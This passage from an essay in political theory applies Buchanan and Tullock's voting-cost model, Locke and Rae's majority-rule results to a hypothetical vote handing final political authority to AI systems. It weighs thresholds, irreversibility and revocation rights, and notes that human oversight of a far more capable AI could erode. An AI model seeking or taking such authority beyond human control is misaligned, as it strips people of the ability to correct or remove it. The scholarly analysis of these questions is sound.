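Let q be the required share of votes. Let external costs be L(1 − q), where L is the loss a person would expect if almost no agreement were needed. Let decision-making costs be dq/(1 − q), where d is the cost under simple majority (q = 50%). Decision-making costs are then 9d at 90%, 99d at 99%, and infinite at unanimity.

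If x = 1 − q is the share of voters that a decision can overrule, the total cost is Lx + d/x − d. Reducing x lowers the first term and raises the second. The two effects balance when L = d/x², so x = √(d/L). If L is larger than d, the best required share is therefore 1 − √(d/L), and the lowest total cost is 2√(dL) − d.

Suppose two decisions have the same bargaining cost, d = 25. L is 100 for the first, perhaps about a road, and 10,000 for the second, which threatens something much more important.

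| Required share | Bargaining cost | Total cost, L = 100 | Total cost, L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 75 | 5,025 |
| 75% | 75 | 100 | 2,575 |
| 90% | 225 | 235 | 1,225 |
| 95% | 475 | 480 | 975 |
| 99% | 2,475 | 2,476 | 2,575 |

Simple majority is best for the road, at a cost of 75. For the second decision, the best share is 95%, at a cost of 975. Simple majority would cost more than five times as much there, almost all of it from the danger of being outvoted. Requiring 99% would also be worse, because the extra bargaining would cost more than the extra protection is worth.

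Suppose that leaving either matter out of collective choice would cost 500. The road should still go to a vote, since 75 is less than 500. The second decision should not, because even the best rule costs 975. A person could agree that 95% is the right threshold for it and still oppose putting it to a vote. If leaving it out would cost 5,000 instead, people should vote on it with a 95% requirement. Any threshold between roughly 50.3% and 99.5% would then be better than not deciding collectively, but simple majority would be slightly worse.

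The straight-line formula probably understates external costs for decisions about basic rights, where Buchanan and Tullock expected the danger to persist until nearly everyone had to agree. Replacing L(1 − q) with L√(1 − q) gives a curve that fits this expectation. With L still at 10,000, the best threshold rises only from 95% to about 97%, but the lowest total cost rises from 975 to about 2,540. Anyone who put the cost of leaving the matter out at 2,000 would now want to keep it off the ballot. In this example, the shape of the curve affects whether to hold a vote more than it affects the best threshold.

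### How supporters and opponents of handover would fill in the numbers

A supporter who trusts the AIs expects little harm even from a handover that passed against her wishes, so she sets L at 400. She thinks long negotiations would delay cures and wealth for everybody, so she sets d at 100. She believes continued human rule would bring wars and wasted opportunities, so she puts the cost of leaving the matter out at 5,000. Her best rule is simple majority, with a total cost of 300. Because this is far below 5,000, she sees an overwhelming case for holding the vote.

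An opponent might set L at 1,000,000 because he would permanently lose all say over the future. He leaves d at 25, since he sees no hurry, and puts the cost of continued human government at 500. His best threshold is 99.5%, but even that rule has a cost of 9,975, which is more than 500, so he does not want a vote. If no compensation would make him accept the handover, L has no upper limit. As L grows, the best threshold approaches unanimity, and the cost of even the best rule eventually exceeds any cost he could assign to continued human government.

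They could disagree even if their estimates were closer. Suppose both accept L = 10,000 and d = 25, and differ only about the cost of continued human rule, which she puts at 5,000 and he puts at 500. She wants a vote and he does not. But by her figures, the best rule now requires 95% support, so an 80% vote for the handover would fail.

Buchanan and Tullock came close to the supporter's argument when they discussed dictatorship. In *The Calculus of Consent*, they wrote that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if bargaining were the only cost. They also conceded that giving all power to one decision-maker might seem perfectly rational if people could easily identify the common good and wanted to promote it, and even more so if something could guarantee that the ruler stayed benevolent. Bentham's Bulldog's conditions for a handover, which include strong evidence that the AIs are not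 scheming, are an attempt at such a guarantee.

Buchanan and Tullock objected that people's interests differ. They argued that someone who thinks he might disagree with the dictator and suffer for it "will never rationally support" giving important powers to a single authority. "Never" is stronger than their own model justifies. In that model, a possible loss is a cost to compare with other costs, so a small enough chance of a limited loss could be worth accepting. A supporter can fairly point this out, though she would still have to persuade the opponent that his loss would be limited.

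Buchanan and Tullock identified one such limit for ordinary governments. A person who can move to another town or country never has to lose more than the cost of moving. This limit would keep L low for a local experiment with AI government, but not for the standard case, in which the AIs would have final authority everywhere.

The theory has no method for averaging the supporter's numbers with the opponent's, because each person calculates only his or her own costs and everyone must then agree on the rule. Buchanan and Tullock expected people at that stage to disagree mostly about how different rules would work, which discussion could narrow. The supporter and the opponent disagree partly in this way, so evidence about how AIs behave, or about how dangerous continued human rule would be, could bring their figures closer together. But part of the opponent's L is the value he places on humans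 governing themselves, and he could accept all of the supporter's predictions without lowering that part.

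## Is a handover a choice of rules or a choice within them?

Buchanan and Tullock required everyone's agreement only for a choice of rules, so whether a handover counts as one may matter more than anyone's estimate of the costs.

### What Buchanan meant by a rule

In the preface to *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock defined a constitution as a set of rules that people agree on in advance and then act within. Their first example was the preface itself, which they called the constitution of a jointly written book because it settled who deserved credit for which chapter before either was tempted to claim the best parts.

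Their definition of a constitution is only as clear as the word "rule", and Hamlin (2021), in *The rule of rules*, found no explicit or detailed definition of that word in Buchanan's published work. Even in the 1985 book that Hamlin considers perhaps the fullest treatment, Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan moved from the rules of parlour games to those of the road and then the market, and took the meaning of "rule" to be obvious each time. It usually is obvious for parlour games, but a handover is harder to classify because it has some features of a rule and lacks others.

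Hamlin therefore spelled out what Buchanan seems to have meant by a rule. A political or social rule is an authoritative guide to individual behaviour that operates "across individuals, circumstance, and time". Its authority distinguishes it from advice. It can restrict people or give someone power, as when it creates an office and lists what the holder may do. It can exist without enforcement and arise by any procedure, but it has to treat many cases alike over time, and Hamlin writes that if it changes to suit each case it is scarcely a rule.

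People still have to decide which rules count as constitutional. Hamlin describes two extreme answers. The narrow one is that only a country's founding document is constitutional and every other law is ordinary politics. A country whose document didn't specify who makes the laws could then treat a handover as routine business. The broad one is that all rules are constitutional, even parking regulations, and only people's behaviour under them is not. Hamlin prefers a hierarchy. A university, for example, operates under national law and makes regulations under its own founding rules. The same regulation can be a choice of rules for the students and a choice within rules for the university.

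In a hierarchy like this, nearly every law is a choice of rules for somebody. The important question about a handover is whether it changes the rules at the top, which determine who has the final say over all the other rules.

### Three tests

Buchanan and Tullock left no checklist for sorting decisions into stages. Three tests can be inferred from their work and Hamlin's.

**Does the decision settle who will make later decisions, or how they will make them?** A law on elections does, while a speed limit does not. Legal theorists, following H. L. A. Hart, call rules about making rules "secondary" and the rules people obey day to day "primary". This test is the closest to Buchanan and Tullock's concerns, since their book is about choosing decision-making rules.

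**Does it alter established rights?** In their 1962 theory, Buchanan and Tullock wanted near-unanimity for decisions that alter established rights, but they did not necessarily move those decisions to the constitutional stage. Their zoning example, for instance, is a decision under an existing constitution. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan (1975) later made the definition of rights part of the founding agreement, along with limits on behaviour, the terms of enforcement and the rules for collective decisions, so that redefining people's rights reopens the constitution.

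**Is the handover general and lasting?** Letting AI systems negotiate all treaties from now on is general and lasting, unlike letting one negotiate a single treaty. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to agree more easily on general, lasting rules, because nobody can foresee exactly whom such rules will favour.

The tests can give different results. The compulsory purchase of one house changes the owner's rights, but it is not general and leaves the same people in charge. The test of who decides should count most, because a law can change rights or last for centuries while the community keeps its power to decide again.

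### Five cases from adviser to successor

| Case | Settles who decides? | Alters rights? | General and lasting? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adviser to a legislature | No | No | No | Policy |
| AI agency under a repealable statute | In its own field | Sometimes | General, until repeal | Usually policy |
| AI legislature that voters can dismiss | Yes | Yes | General, until dismissal | Choice of rules |
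| Standard case | Yes, for all later decisions | Yes | Permanent, but perhaps not general | Choice of rules, or neither |
| Handover after which humanity dies out | Yes | Depends on how people die out | Permanent, with no people left under it | Probably neither |

Suppose a parliament buys an AI system that drafts bills and forecasts their effects. Members read the drafts and vote on them. The system's advice isn't binding, and parliament can cancel the contract next year, so buying the system is a policy, much like hiring economists. If members began approving every draft unread, the AI might end up governing without any further vote, but that transfer of power would happen gradually and would not result from the purchase itself.

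Next, parliament passes a statute that lets an AI agency set speed limits nationwide. The agency now makes rules for drivers, but the country's highest rules have not changed, because parliament created the agency under them and can abolish it the same way.

One of Buchanan and Tullock's own examples complicates the distinction between choosing rules and choosing within them. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they compared letting any resident order road repairs with putting one commissioner in sole charge of them, and they treated both as decision-making rules that a person might assess at the constitutional stage. An AI agency could be constitutional in the same way if the founding agreement gave it control of the roads. If a legislature creates the agency by a statute it can repeal, "policy" seems the better description. But if the agency could evict or imprison people,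 Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning about rights would require much more than a simple majority.

The classification changes with an AI legislature. Suppose a country gives an AI system the power to make all its laws and set all its taxes, and every four years voters can dismiss it and bring back an elected parliament. The classification here depends mostly on the test of who decides. Parliament has lost all its lawmaking power, rather than delegating one subject and keeping the rest. People also lose the right to stand for parliament and to choose its members. The arrangement they have adopted still looks like a constitution, with an office, a list of powers and a way to remove the holder.

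In the standard case voters lose that power of removal. The AIs then decide on laws and on who will decide after them, which no ordinary constitutional amendment settles for good. People keep their lives and possessions, but all their rights, not only their political ones, would now depend on the AIs. Buchanan gave the example of two boys who divide some marbles, agree on a game and appoint a referee to enforce its rules. He objected to the idea that the state defines rights, because the referee would then choose both the division of the marbles and the rules of the game. After a handover the AIs could similarly decide both what rights people have and what laws they live under.

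The standard case also does less well on generality than it first appears to. The rule "the AIs decide" applies to everyone for ever, but people can work out from it only whom to obey, not what the AIs will require in any future case. A traffic code, by contrast, lets a driver work out what to do at the next junction.

Finally, suppose the AIs take authority and the last human being dies a century later. If the AIs kill or sterilise people, the decision destroys people's most basic rights, but if everyone freely chooses not to have children, it is much less clear that the decision alters an established right. The test of generality gives the same result in both cases. Rules in Hamlin's sense guide individuals' behaviour, and after the last death there would be no human individuals to guide. The AIs might have excellent rules among themselves, but the human group that voted would have arranged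 for its replacement rather than chosen rules to live under.

### Work on constitutions for AI agents

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) has already applied the two-stage theory to AI, in a much milder setting. It considers buildings and cities where software agents bargain on behalf of owners, tenants and operators. One agent might bargain for more heat for a tenant, while another bargains for a lower bill for the owner. The paper proposes a small constitution that would bind every agent, whoever built it, and govern changes to lower rules. The constitution would be harder to amend than those rules.

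To decide which rules should be hard to change, Ghoroghi adapts Buchanan and Tullock's comparison of costs. People can't agree on probabilities for energy prices or the climate in 25 years, so the adapted version compares worst cases instead of expected costs. A rule should be hard to change if the worst harm from leaving it to the parties present exceeds the worst harm from rigidity and delay. The people harmed will typically be absent or not yet born. For example, a permitted range of room temperatures can stay easy to change, and a tenant's agent might be allowed to relax it by up to one degree, but the limits on that power would be harder to change.

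Ghoroghi's scheme has about the same scope as the AI agency in the five cases. Its agents act for human parties, and a separate system checks their commands and blocks those that break the rules. Ghoroghi adds that the checking system will make mistakes, so people need audits, reasons for its decisions and a way to appeal. The standard case would have no separate checker and no human appeal.

Ghoroghi does not extend the worst-case test to a handover, but one could. People not yet born would live with the result, which is a reason to put final human authority among the rules that are hardest to change. A supporter of handover could reply with a different worst case, in which human governments start a catastrophic war that AI rulers would have prevented. The test therefore supports treating a handover as a constitutional matter, but it does not show whether to vote for one.

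AI could also have constitutional effects without anyone transferring authority to it. Constitutions usually set up a society's institutions and protect its basic values, and technology can change those values. People who get used to giving up privacy for free online services may come to care less about privacy. Similarly, a society that relied on AI advice for long enough might come to care more about good decisions than about taking part in them, and then vote for a handover that earlier generations would have refused. The three tests would miss that change in values because they apply to decisions, and nobody would have decided to make the change.

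### The case for calling it a choice of rules

The simplest argument that a handover is a constitutional choice starts from the premise that choosing how a community will make its later decisions is choosing a rule. A handover does this by replacing the rule "voters and their representatives decide" with "the AIs decide".

Buchanan and Tullock's treatment of dictatorship supports the argument. In *The Calculus of Consent* they counted dictatorship among the possible rules for collective decision-making. In the sixth chapter they imagined a "constitutional dictator", someone free to set all the rules alone, and said he could adopt "the rule that only he is to make decisions". They added that requiring general agreement excludes constitutional provisions designed to benefit particular individuals or small groups.

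They conceded that a guarantee of benevolence would strengthen the case for a single ruler, and wrote that constitutional requirements for periodic elections might seem to provide one. They suspected that much of the support for modern administrative government rested on this kind of reasoning. An AI legislature that voters can dismiss would have the same guarantee, but the standard case removes it.

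Supporters of a permanent handover would have to rely on evidence about the AIs, such as tests of their behaviour and their record in smaller roles. That evidence could be better than anything voters know about a politician, since designers can test copies of one system in thousands of situations. But all of it would come from before the handover, whereas elections let people respond to what a ruler does after taking power.

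The concession also depended on people being able to identify the common good easily, which a supporter might expect superintelligent AIs to do for them. Buchanan and Tullock did not think better information would be enough, because they assumed that "men's interests will differ for reasons other than those of ignorance". Even if an AI calculated exactly what Astrid and Carl each stood to gain or lose, they could still want different things. The concession therefore helps the supporter less than it seems to, because it describes a world that Buchanan and Tullock thought most political theorists had wrongly assumed.

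One objection is that this answer may count too many decisions as constitutional. For example, a minister who appoints a harbour master names a new decision-maker without changing the constitution. Defenders of the answer can reply that the harbour master works under rules that other people can still change, whereas a handover replaces the highest authority.

Another objection comes from Buchanan and Tullock's own model. They kept dictatorship apart from the voting rules on their diagrams because it requires naming a specific individual, which made it "much less general". Any voter may be on the winning side of the next majority vote, whereas a dictator always wins. Their method of comparing thresholds therefore does not apply neatly to a proposal that names the AIs as permanent winners. This makes their cost curves difficult to use here, but it hardly shows that a handover is not a choice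 of rules. Hereditary monarchies name a ruling family, and few people would call the law of succession an ordinary policy for that reason.

### The case for calling it ordinary policy

Legislatures routinely delegate decisions to ministers, central banks and safety regulators. Someone could argue that a handover to AIs differs only in size. On this view, if a legislature may let an agency decide on air pollution, it may let AIs decide on air pollution, taxes and defence, and a majority is enough, as it is for other statutes.

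American history offers some support for seeing a handover as a choice within the rules. Mortenson and Bagley (2021), in *Delegation at the Founding*, argue that the generation that wrote the United States Constitution had no general objection to delegating legislative power. They note that the first Congresses passed dozens of laws letting officials and judges make binding rules on some of the most important questions of the time, often with little guidance. They also quote the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who hold that granting authority to the executive is "an exercise of legislative power" and not a transfer of it. On that view, a legislature that put AIs in charge would be legislating.

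British doctrine seems even more favourable. The jurist A. V. Dicey, who gave the classic account of it, held that Parliament can make or unmake any law. Hamlin notes that the United Kingdom has no separate procedure for constitutional rules. In the eighteenth century Parliament used an ordinary statute, the Septennial Act, to extend its own term without asking the voters. Procedurally, a bill to hand Britain to AI could presumably pass in the same way as any ordinary bill.

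But those who defend the widest powers of delegation also assume that the legislature can take the power back. Dicey's doctrine implies that no Parliament can bind a later one, so a later Parliament could repeal the handover. Dicey thought Parliament could give up its sovereignty only by abdicating, as a czar might. Abdication is a strange model for ordinary policy, because a czar who abdicates gives up the power to make policy.

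Mortenson and Bagley set a similar limit. In the abstract of an early version, reproduced in *Mortenson and Bagley on Delegation at the Founding* (2020), they accept delegation so long as Congress did not "irrevocably alienate its power to legislate". They say that agents in eighteenth-century law acted under the "ultimate supervision" of whoever appointed them. They also quote James Wilson, a framer of the Constitution, as saying that the people could delegate lawmaking for a certain period and on certain conditions. A permanent handover has no end date, and no human institution could enforce its conditions afterwards.

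Other scholars reject Mortenson and Bagley's history. Wurman (2020) replies at length in *Nondelegation at the Founding*, and Hamburger (2020), in *Delegating or Divesting?*, calls their most central historical claims mistaken. This dispute matters a good deal for an AI agency with broad powers, but much less for the standard case. If Mortenson and Bagley are right, legislatures can delegate very broadly but not irrevocably, and if their critics are right, legislatures have less power to delegate than that. Neither view makes a permanent handover an ordinary use of legislative power.

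Scope is also a problem, because the standard case covers the whole world and no existing legislature has worldwide authority to delegate. The British Parliament, for example, could hand over at most Britain.

Buchanan and Tullock would classify a handover by what it does rather than by the legal procedure used, since a country can change its most basic rules by a procedure designed for minor ones. Even if a handover were a policy, it would take away established political rights, so by their reasoning it would need near-unanimity, and an 80% vote might still be too small.

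### The case for calling it neither

People who choose rules normally go on to live and make decisions under them, and choosing a policy leaves the rules in place. After a handover in the standard case, humans would no longer make final decisions about rules or policies, so perhaps the handover is neither a choice of rules nor a choice within them.

Locke made a related argument about legislatures in the *Second Treatise* (1689). He reasoned that a legislature has only the power the people granted it. They granted it a power "to make Laws, and not to make Legislators", so it cannot pass its lawmaking power to anyone else. In the same way, a man hired to manage an estate may sell the harvest, but he may not appoint a new manager and leave.

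American judges still disagree about this argument. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General decide whether its new registration rules for sex offenders applied to people convicted before it passed. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, quoting Locke's statement that a legislature cannot transfer the power of making laws. Justice Elena Kagan warned that if this kind of delegation were unlawful, most of government would be too.

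Her warning exposes a weakness in a strict reading of Locke, which would forbid the AI agency as well as the AI sovereign. Mortenson and Bagley add that lawmaking power cannot be untransferable by nature, because the people had already transferred it to the legislature. They also searched the records of the Constitution's drafting and ratification and of the first ten years of Congress, and did not find the Latin maxim that a delegate may not delegate. These two replies count against Gorsuch's use of Locke as evidence of what the framers believed. They leave Locke's own argument mostly intact, since he never denied that the people could transfer the power, only that their agents could do it for them.

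For the same reason, Locke's argument does not apply to a referendum. He wrote that "the People alone" can decide whose hands the lawmaking power should be in, and in the standard case every adult votes, so the people would be deciding this. His argument is a good reason why a parliament should not hand over the world by statute, but it fits the first answer, that a handover is a choice of rules, better than the third.

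Elsewhere Locke went further and limited the power of the people themselves. He argued that nobody can give away more power than he has. Since nobody has arbitrary power over his own life, nobody can give such power to a ruler. Locke also thought that an absolute monarch and his subjects do not belong to one political society, because they have no common judge to settle disputes. In the standard case, people and AIs might likewise have no common judge. If Locke is right, a handover would end the existing society rather than give it a new constitution, at least as far as relations between people and AIs are concerned.

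A supporter of handover could also reply with Locke's distinction between absolute and arbitrary power. A general can order a soldier to near-certain death but cannot take a penny of the soldier's money, because the general has his power only in order to preserve the army. AIs might similarly have final authority and still govern by published laws for people's benefit. The comparison is limited, though, because a general who steals from his soldiers is answerable to a government, while AIs with final authority would have no government above them.

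Locke also supposed that early societies had let "some one good and excellent Man" rule with no safeguard except his character. In his account, later rulers were worse, and people did not feel secure until they had placed lawmaking in collective bodies. AI rulers could also change a great deal, even though an AI need not die and leave power to a worse successor. Newer systems might replace the original ones, and Bentham's Bulldog wants the ruling AIs to keep revising their values.

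Locke based his limits on consent on natural law, which he identified with the will of God, but Buchanan and Tullock looked for no standard beyond agreement. In *Constitutional Contract*, Buchanan even treated slavery as a possible agreement, in which the weak work for the strong and in exchange keep something more than bare subsistence. He was trying to make his model fully general and was not recommending slavery. Still, it is hard to claim that his theory excludes agreements to submit.

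The third answer has better support in how Buchanan and Tullock described their subject. They treated human beings as "the only ultimate choice-makers" and the state as something people construct and can therefore improve. They set aside as irrelevant any theory that divides society into rulers and ruled. They also wrote that if people chose a single rule for all collective decisions, there would be no constitution in the normal sense. In the standard case, "the AIs decide" would be the only rule that ultimately mattered. The handover would create a kind of society that their theory was not meant to describe, even if the vote for it looked like a constitutional choice.

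The first answer is better if one looks at the vote, and the third if one looks at what follows it. When people vote, they are choosing who will govern, which is clearly a constitutional decision. Afterwards they have no rules of their own to choose. The card players face something similar if they decide to stop playing, since that decision is neither a move in the game nor a rule for the next hand. If all five agree, nobody has a complaint, whatever the rulebook says. Unlike the players, though, people under a worldwide AI government could not leave.

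In the standard case, the view that a handover is a policy choice is the weakest of the three answers, since even its best authorities assume that the legislature can take its power back. If a handover is instead a choice of rules, or neither, then accepting majority rule for roads and taxes does not commit anyone to accepting an 80% vote for a handover. A yes vote from every adult would meet Buchanan and Tullock's condition if a handover is a choice of rules. But if it is neither, someone could still object that the voters had no right to give away a power that their children would otherwise have inherited.

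## Does the case for majority rule cover a permanent, one-time decision?

A supporter of handover could set aside whether it is a choice of rules or of policy and ask directly whether majority rule suits it. That depends on why majority rule is acceptable for roads and taxes. Buchanan and Tullock's main reason was that people vote many times, so someone who loses one vote can expect to win others.

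### Winning some and losing some

In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock explained how a self-interested person could agree to a rule that will sometimes work against him. They wrote that he can compare his expected gains and losses because he sees a "chain of separate choices" ahead of him.

The ninth chapter of their book, *The Structure of the Models*, explains why such a person might not even ask for compensation when he loses. He may expect to be in the minority about as often as in the majority, and to care about as much each time. If so, a rule that made majorities pay minorities would require him to pay on some occasions and let him collect on others. The payments would roughly cancel out, but negotiating them would still take time, so he might as well let the majority decide without paying.

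Buchanan and Tullock attached three conditions to this argument. Enough issues of this kind must come up for the wins and losses to cancel. The person must feel fairly confident that he won't be in the minority more often than average. The third condition, which they considered the most restrictive, is that there must be some way to separate these issues from ones that a minority cares about much more than the majority does. They also wrote that their analysis was "not designed" for "single, isolated issues".

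Buchanan still held this view in later work. Vanberg (2021), in *A Square Peg in a Round Hole*, quotes him on rules that apply "over a long sequence of periods", with many choices made during that time.

A supporter of handover could correctly point out that "the AIs decide" would also apply over many periods, with thousands of decisions, and that each person would like some and dislike others. But that mixture would depend on what the AIs chose to do, whereas majority rule gives people a reason to expect a mixture because their own votes help decide who wins.

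### The last vote that counts

Buchanan and Tullock described what majority rule does when there is only one decision. In their example, five people must divide a single lot of manna from heaven, and any three can decide how. The first three to join forces take it all, even if the other two want it far more. The losers have no later vote in which to recover their losses and nothing to offer in exchange for a share. A handover to AI differs in that its supporters expect it to benefit the objectors too, but it is also the last decision on which anyone's vote has final effect.

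The number of votes affects a person's risk more than her average result. Suppose she has a 55% chance of being on the winning side of any vote. If she faces 100 independent votes and gains or loses 10 on each, she comes out 100 ahead on average and has only about a 13% chance of ending up behind. If she faces a single vote worth 1,000 either way, her average gain is still 100, but she has a 45% chance of losing 1,000. Buchanan and Tullock's cost curves use expected values, so they would show no difference between the two cases, even though people who buy insurance to avoid large losses would prefer the 100 smaller votes.

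A series of votes also lets coalitions change. In *Simple Majority Voting*, the tenth chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, 100 farmers vote on repairs to their local roads. If 51 of them agree to repair only their own roads and make everyone share the bill, the other 49 can win over two of the 51 by promising them excellent roads. The new majority is just as easy to break up. The minority therefore has some protection, because it can always offer a few members of the majority something to switch sides. After a handover, people could still make such offers, but the AIs would not need their votes.

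Buchanan and Tullock recognised that the protection can fail in human societies too. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they said their analysis had little relevance where a sharp division between classes, races or religions produces predictable coalitions and one of them clearly has the upper hand. They thought a society could avoid this if people could move between groups, but no governed human could join the governing AIs.

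Vote-trading could still affect the handover vote, and in a legislature it would favour the objectors. A member who opposes the handover can offer to support a colleague's railway next year in exchange for a vote against it. A supporter cannot credibly offer the same for a vote in favour, because if the handover passes, the AIs will decide about the railway.

In a referendum, voters can hardly trade votes. They don't know which issues will come up next, each of them is a tiny part of the electorate, and the secret ballot prevents anyone from checking whether a promise was kept. The vote of someone passionately opposed therefore counts for no more than the vote of someone slightly in favour. Buchanan and Tullock considered this a serious defect. They imagined a national referendum that banned Southern Democrats from free radio time, and argued that such a ban could never pass Congress, because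 the threatened minority's allies would trade votes to stop it. This argument favours having a legislature decide on a handover, whereas Locke's favoured letting the people decide directly.

The size of the losses also matters. In another of Buchanan and Tullock's examples, 51 voters each gain $100 from a law and 49 each lose $100. Majority rule passes the law, and the gains exceed the losses by $200. If the 49 each lost $200 instead, the law would still pass, but the losses would exceed the gains by $4,700. Their extreme case is a vote on whether to execute one of the voters, who would presumably care more about the result than the people voting for it.

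The standard case is less extreme, since everyone keeps their life and possessions. A supporter could add that one vote among billions gives a person almost no influence, so an objector gives up very little. The objector can answer that he also loses the protection of other people's votes. Elections have removed governments that would have harmed him, even if his own vote never decided one.

### A case for majority rule that needs only one vote

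The best argument for majority rule here comes from outside Buchanan and Tullock's theory. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, the political scientist Douglas Rae (1969) asked which voting rule gives a typical person the best chance of getting his or her way. A vote can disappoint that person by rejecting a proposal the person wanted or by adopting one the person opposed. Rae treated these outcomes as equally bad. He left out differences in how strongly people feel because he thought nobody knew how to handle them in theory.

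Rae's answer was simple majority. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, then proved that simple majority makes disappointment less likely than any other threshold does, provided that the person doesn't know their future preferences and that members vote independently.

Dora sits on a hypothetical committee of five, in which each member is equally likely to vote yes or no. The five votes have 32 equally likely combinations, and the table counts those in which Dora doesn't get the result she voted for.

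| Yes votes required | Dora wants the change but doesn't get it | Dora opposes the change but gets it | Dora gets her way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 53.125% |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 62.5% |
| 3 (majority) | 5 | 5 | 68.75% |
| 4 | 11 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 15 | 0 | 53.125% |

Under majority rule, Dora votes yes and loses if at most one of the other four agrees with her, which can happen in five ways. She votes no and loses in another five, so she gets her way in 22 of the 32 cases. Under unanimity, she gets her way in all 16 cases where she votes no, but in only one of the 16 where she votes yes, because the other four must all vote yes too. That makes 17 out of 32, just over half.

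Majority rule gives the larger side what it wants in every vote, so it satisfies as many people as possible each time. Someone equally likely to be any of the voters therefore has the best chance of being satisfied under majority rule. This argument works for a single vote as well as for a thousand, so the fact that a handover happens only once doesn't refute it.

If voters were independent and evenly divided, majority rule's advantage over unanimity would shrink from about 16 percentage points with five voters to about four with 101, and to less than a thousandth of a point with several billion. But real voters influence one another and share experiences, so their votes can split very unevenly. If 80% favour the handover and 20% oppose it, 80% of people get their way under majority rule and 20% under unanimity. Dropping the assumption of independence can therefore strengthen the case for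 majority rule.

Correlation between people's preferences can also weaken the case for majority rule when some people care more than others. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) finds that majority rule is often the best procedure among those that treat people alike and give nobody a reason to lie. But in some settings where preferences are correlated, another such procedure is better for everyone. A handover to AI could easily be one of those settings, since a shared religion or a widely reported AI disaster could change both how millions of people vote and how strongly they feel.

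Rae also noticed that if three of the five members form a lasting coalition, settling every question among themselves by majority and then voting together, each of the three gets their way 75% of the time. The other two have no influence, so the result matches their wishes only 50% of the time, compared with 53.125% under unanimity. So someone who expects to be permanently left out should prefer unanimity even if both kinds of disappointment are equally bad.

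A supporter of AI rule might appeal to Rae's measure. AIs that always did what most people wanted would satisfy Dora as often as majority rule does, and they might do better than any ballot if they could tell how much each person cared. But Dora would have no vote to help make sure they kept doing what most people wanted.

### When one disappointment is worse than the other

Rae remarked that a conservative would probably give unwanted change more weight than unwanted stability. The calculation below extends his model to the handover by giving unwanted change more weight, but the specific weights do not come from Rae or Taylor.

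Suppose being denied a wanted handover counts as 1 and living under an unwanted one counts as w. Each person can set w by imagining herself on each losing side. Using the counts in the table, the expected disappointment is (5 + 5w)/32 when the handover needs three votes out of five, (11 + w)/32 when it needs four, and 15/32 when it needs all five. Of these three rules, simple majority therefore gives the lowest expected disappointment when w is below 1.5, four out of five when w is between 1.5 and 4, and unanimity when w is above 4.

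The same reasoning works for an electorate of any size. To minimize total disappointment, a handover should pass only if its supporters outnumber its opponents by more than w to one, so the required share of votes is w/(1 + w). That is 50% when w is 1, 75% when w is 3 and 90% when w is 9. An 80% vote is enough only if an unwanted handover is, on average, less than four times as bad as being denied a wanted one. These figures leave out the time and effort needed to reach agreement. Including them would lower the best threshold. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* argues more generally that the threshold should fit the distribution of preferences, and treats Rae's result as applying to symmetric cases.

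An objector will probably say that w is enormous, because an unwanted handover is permanent. A serious reply is that losing the handover may also be grave and permanent, since no later vote could bring back people killed in a war that AI rulers would have prevented. On this view w might be 1, which makes simple majority the right rule, or even lower. If w is below two-thirds, requiring two votes out of five would be better than requiring three, so a supporter who relies on this argument should be willing to let a minority impose the handover. Few supporters who want people's agreement would accept that.

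The reply also assumes that the benefits come from the AIs' final authority, and many of them might not. An AI could discover a cure for cancer while humans kept the power to overrule it. Preventing a war is a better example of a benefit that depends on final authority, because governments might ignore an AI that could only advise them. The reply is weaker if people could get most of the expected benefits without ceding that authority.

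When a handover fails, its supporters can usually propose it again, but when it passes, its opponents cannot reverse it. If a vote took place every year and had a 10% chance of passing each time, the chance of a handover within 20 years would be about 88%, because supporters would need to win only once. People who choose a threshold with a single vote in mind may therefore get much less protection than they expect, unless they also limit how often a handover can be put to a vote.

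*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner, 2012) studies a similar choice outside the context of AI, in which voters can approve an irreversible project now or wait and learn more about whether they want it. The best rule is a supermajority. But a higher threshold can also make voters less cautious in the first vote, so a project that would have failed under simple majority may pass immediately. Presumably some voters approve it now because they expect a later vote to be hard to win. In the same way, a seven-eighths rule might tempt supporters of handover to accept the first tolerable AI when they would have done better to wait for a safer one.

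Voters can also misjudge what is good for them. Dougherty and colleagues simulated this and found that when one group consistently misjudges a proposal, very high thresholds can block a change that would have benefited everyone. In ordinary politics, people can correct a mistaken rejection or a mistaken approval at a later vote, but in the standard case they could correct only a mistaken rejection, because approval is permanent.

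Countries sometimes make nearly irreversible decisions by simple majority. That would have been enough for independence in Quebec's 1995 referendum and Scotland's in 2014, though Montenegro required 55% in 2006. But a newly independent country still holds elections and can try to rejoin the state it left, so its voters can respond to a mistake even if they can't undo it.

### A written right to take power back

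Buchanan and Tullock's argument depends on people continuing to make collective decisions, so that those who lose one vote have a chance to win later ones. They never said that every majority decision must be reversible. A town that votes to cut down a forest, for example, can't undo the loss with another vote. A handover to AI might meet their condition if its terms included a right to end it.

If the right worked, people would be voting on a milder proposal than the standard case, close to the AI legislature that voters can dismiss. Majority rule would then be easier to defend, since the people who lost the vote could campaign to remove the AIs, and those who won might change their minds. But if removing the AIs took two-thirds of the vote, the handover would continue even if 60% of people had come to regret it. If the AIs' authority instead expired every ten years unless a majority renewed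 it, supporters would have to find the votes to keep it.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines whether such a right would work under an arrangement much more cautious than the standard case. A superintelligent system has authority in one limited area, such as checking that countries obey treaties. Human institutions run everything else, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must periodically renew its authority. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. He argues that even then, the people in charge of it could gradually lose the ability to use their powers.

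He draws a comparison with central banks, which know more about monetary policy than the legislators who oversee them. The legislators can still check whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and eventually replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. A secretive bank, for example, may still have to answer to a committee. But every check requires the overseers to judge the bank's performance for themselves. If an AI is so far beyond its overseers that they can't judge its performance, all the checks weaken together.

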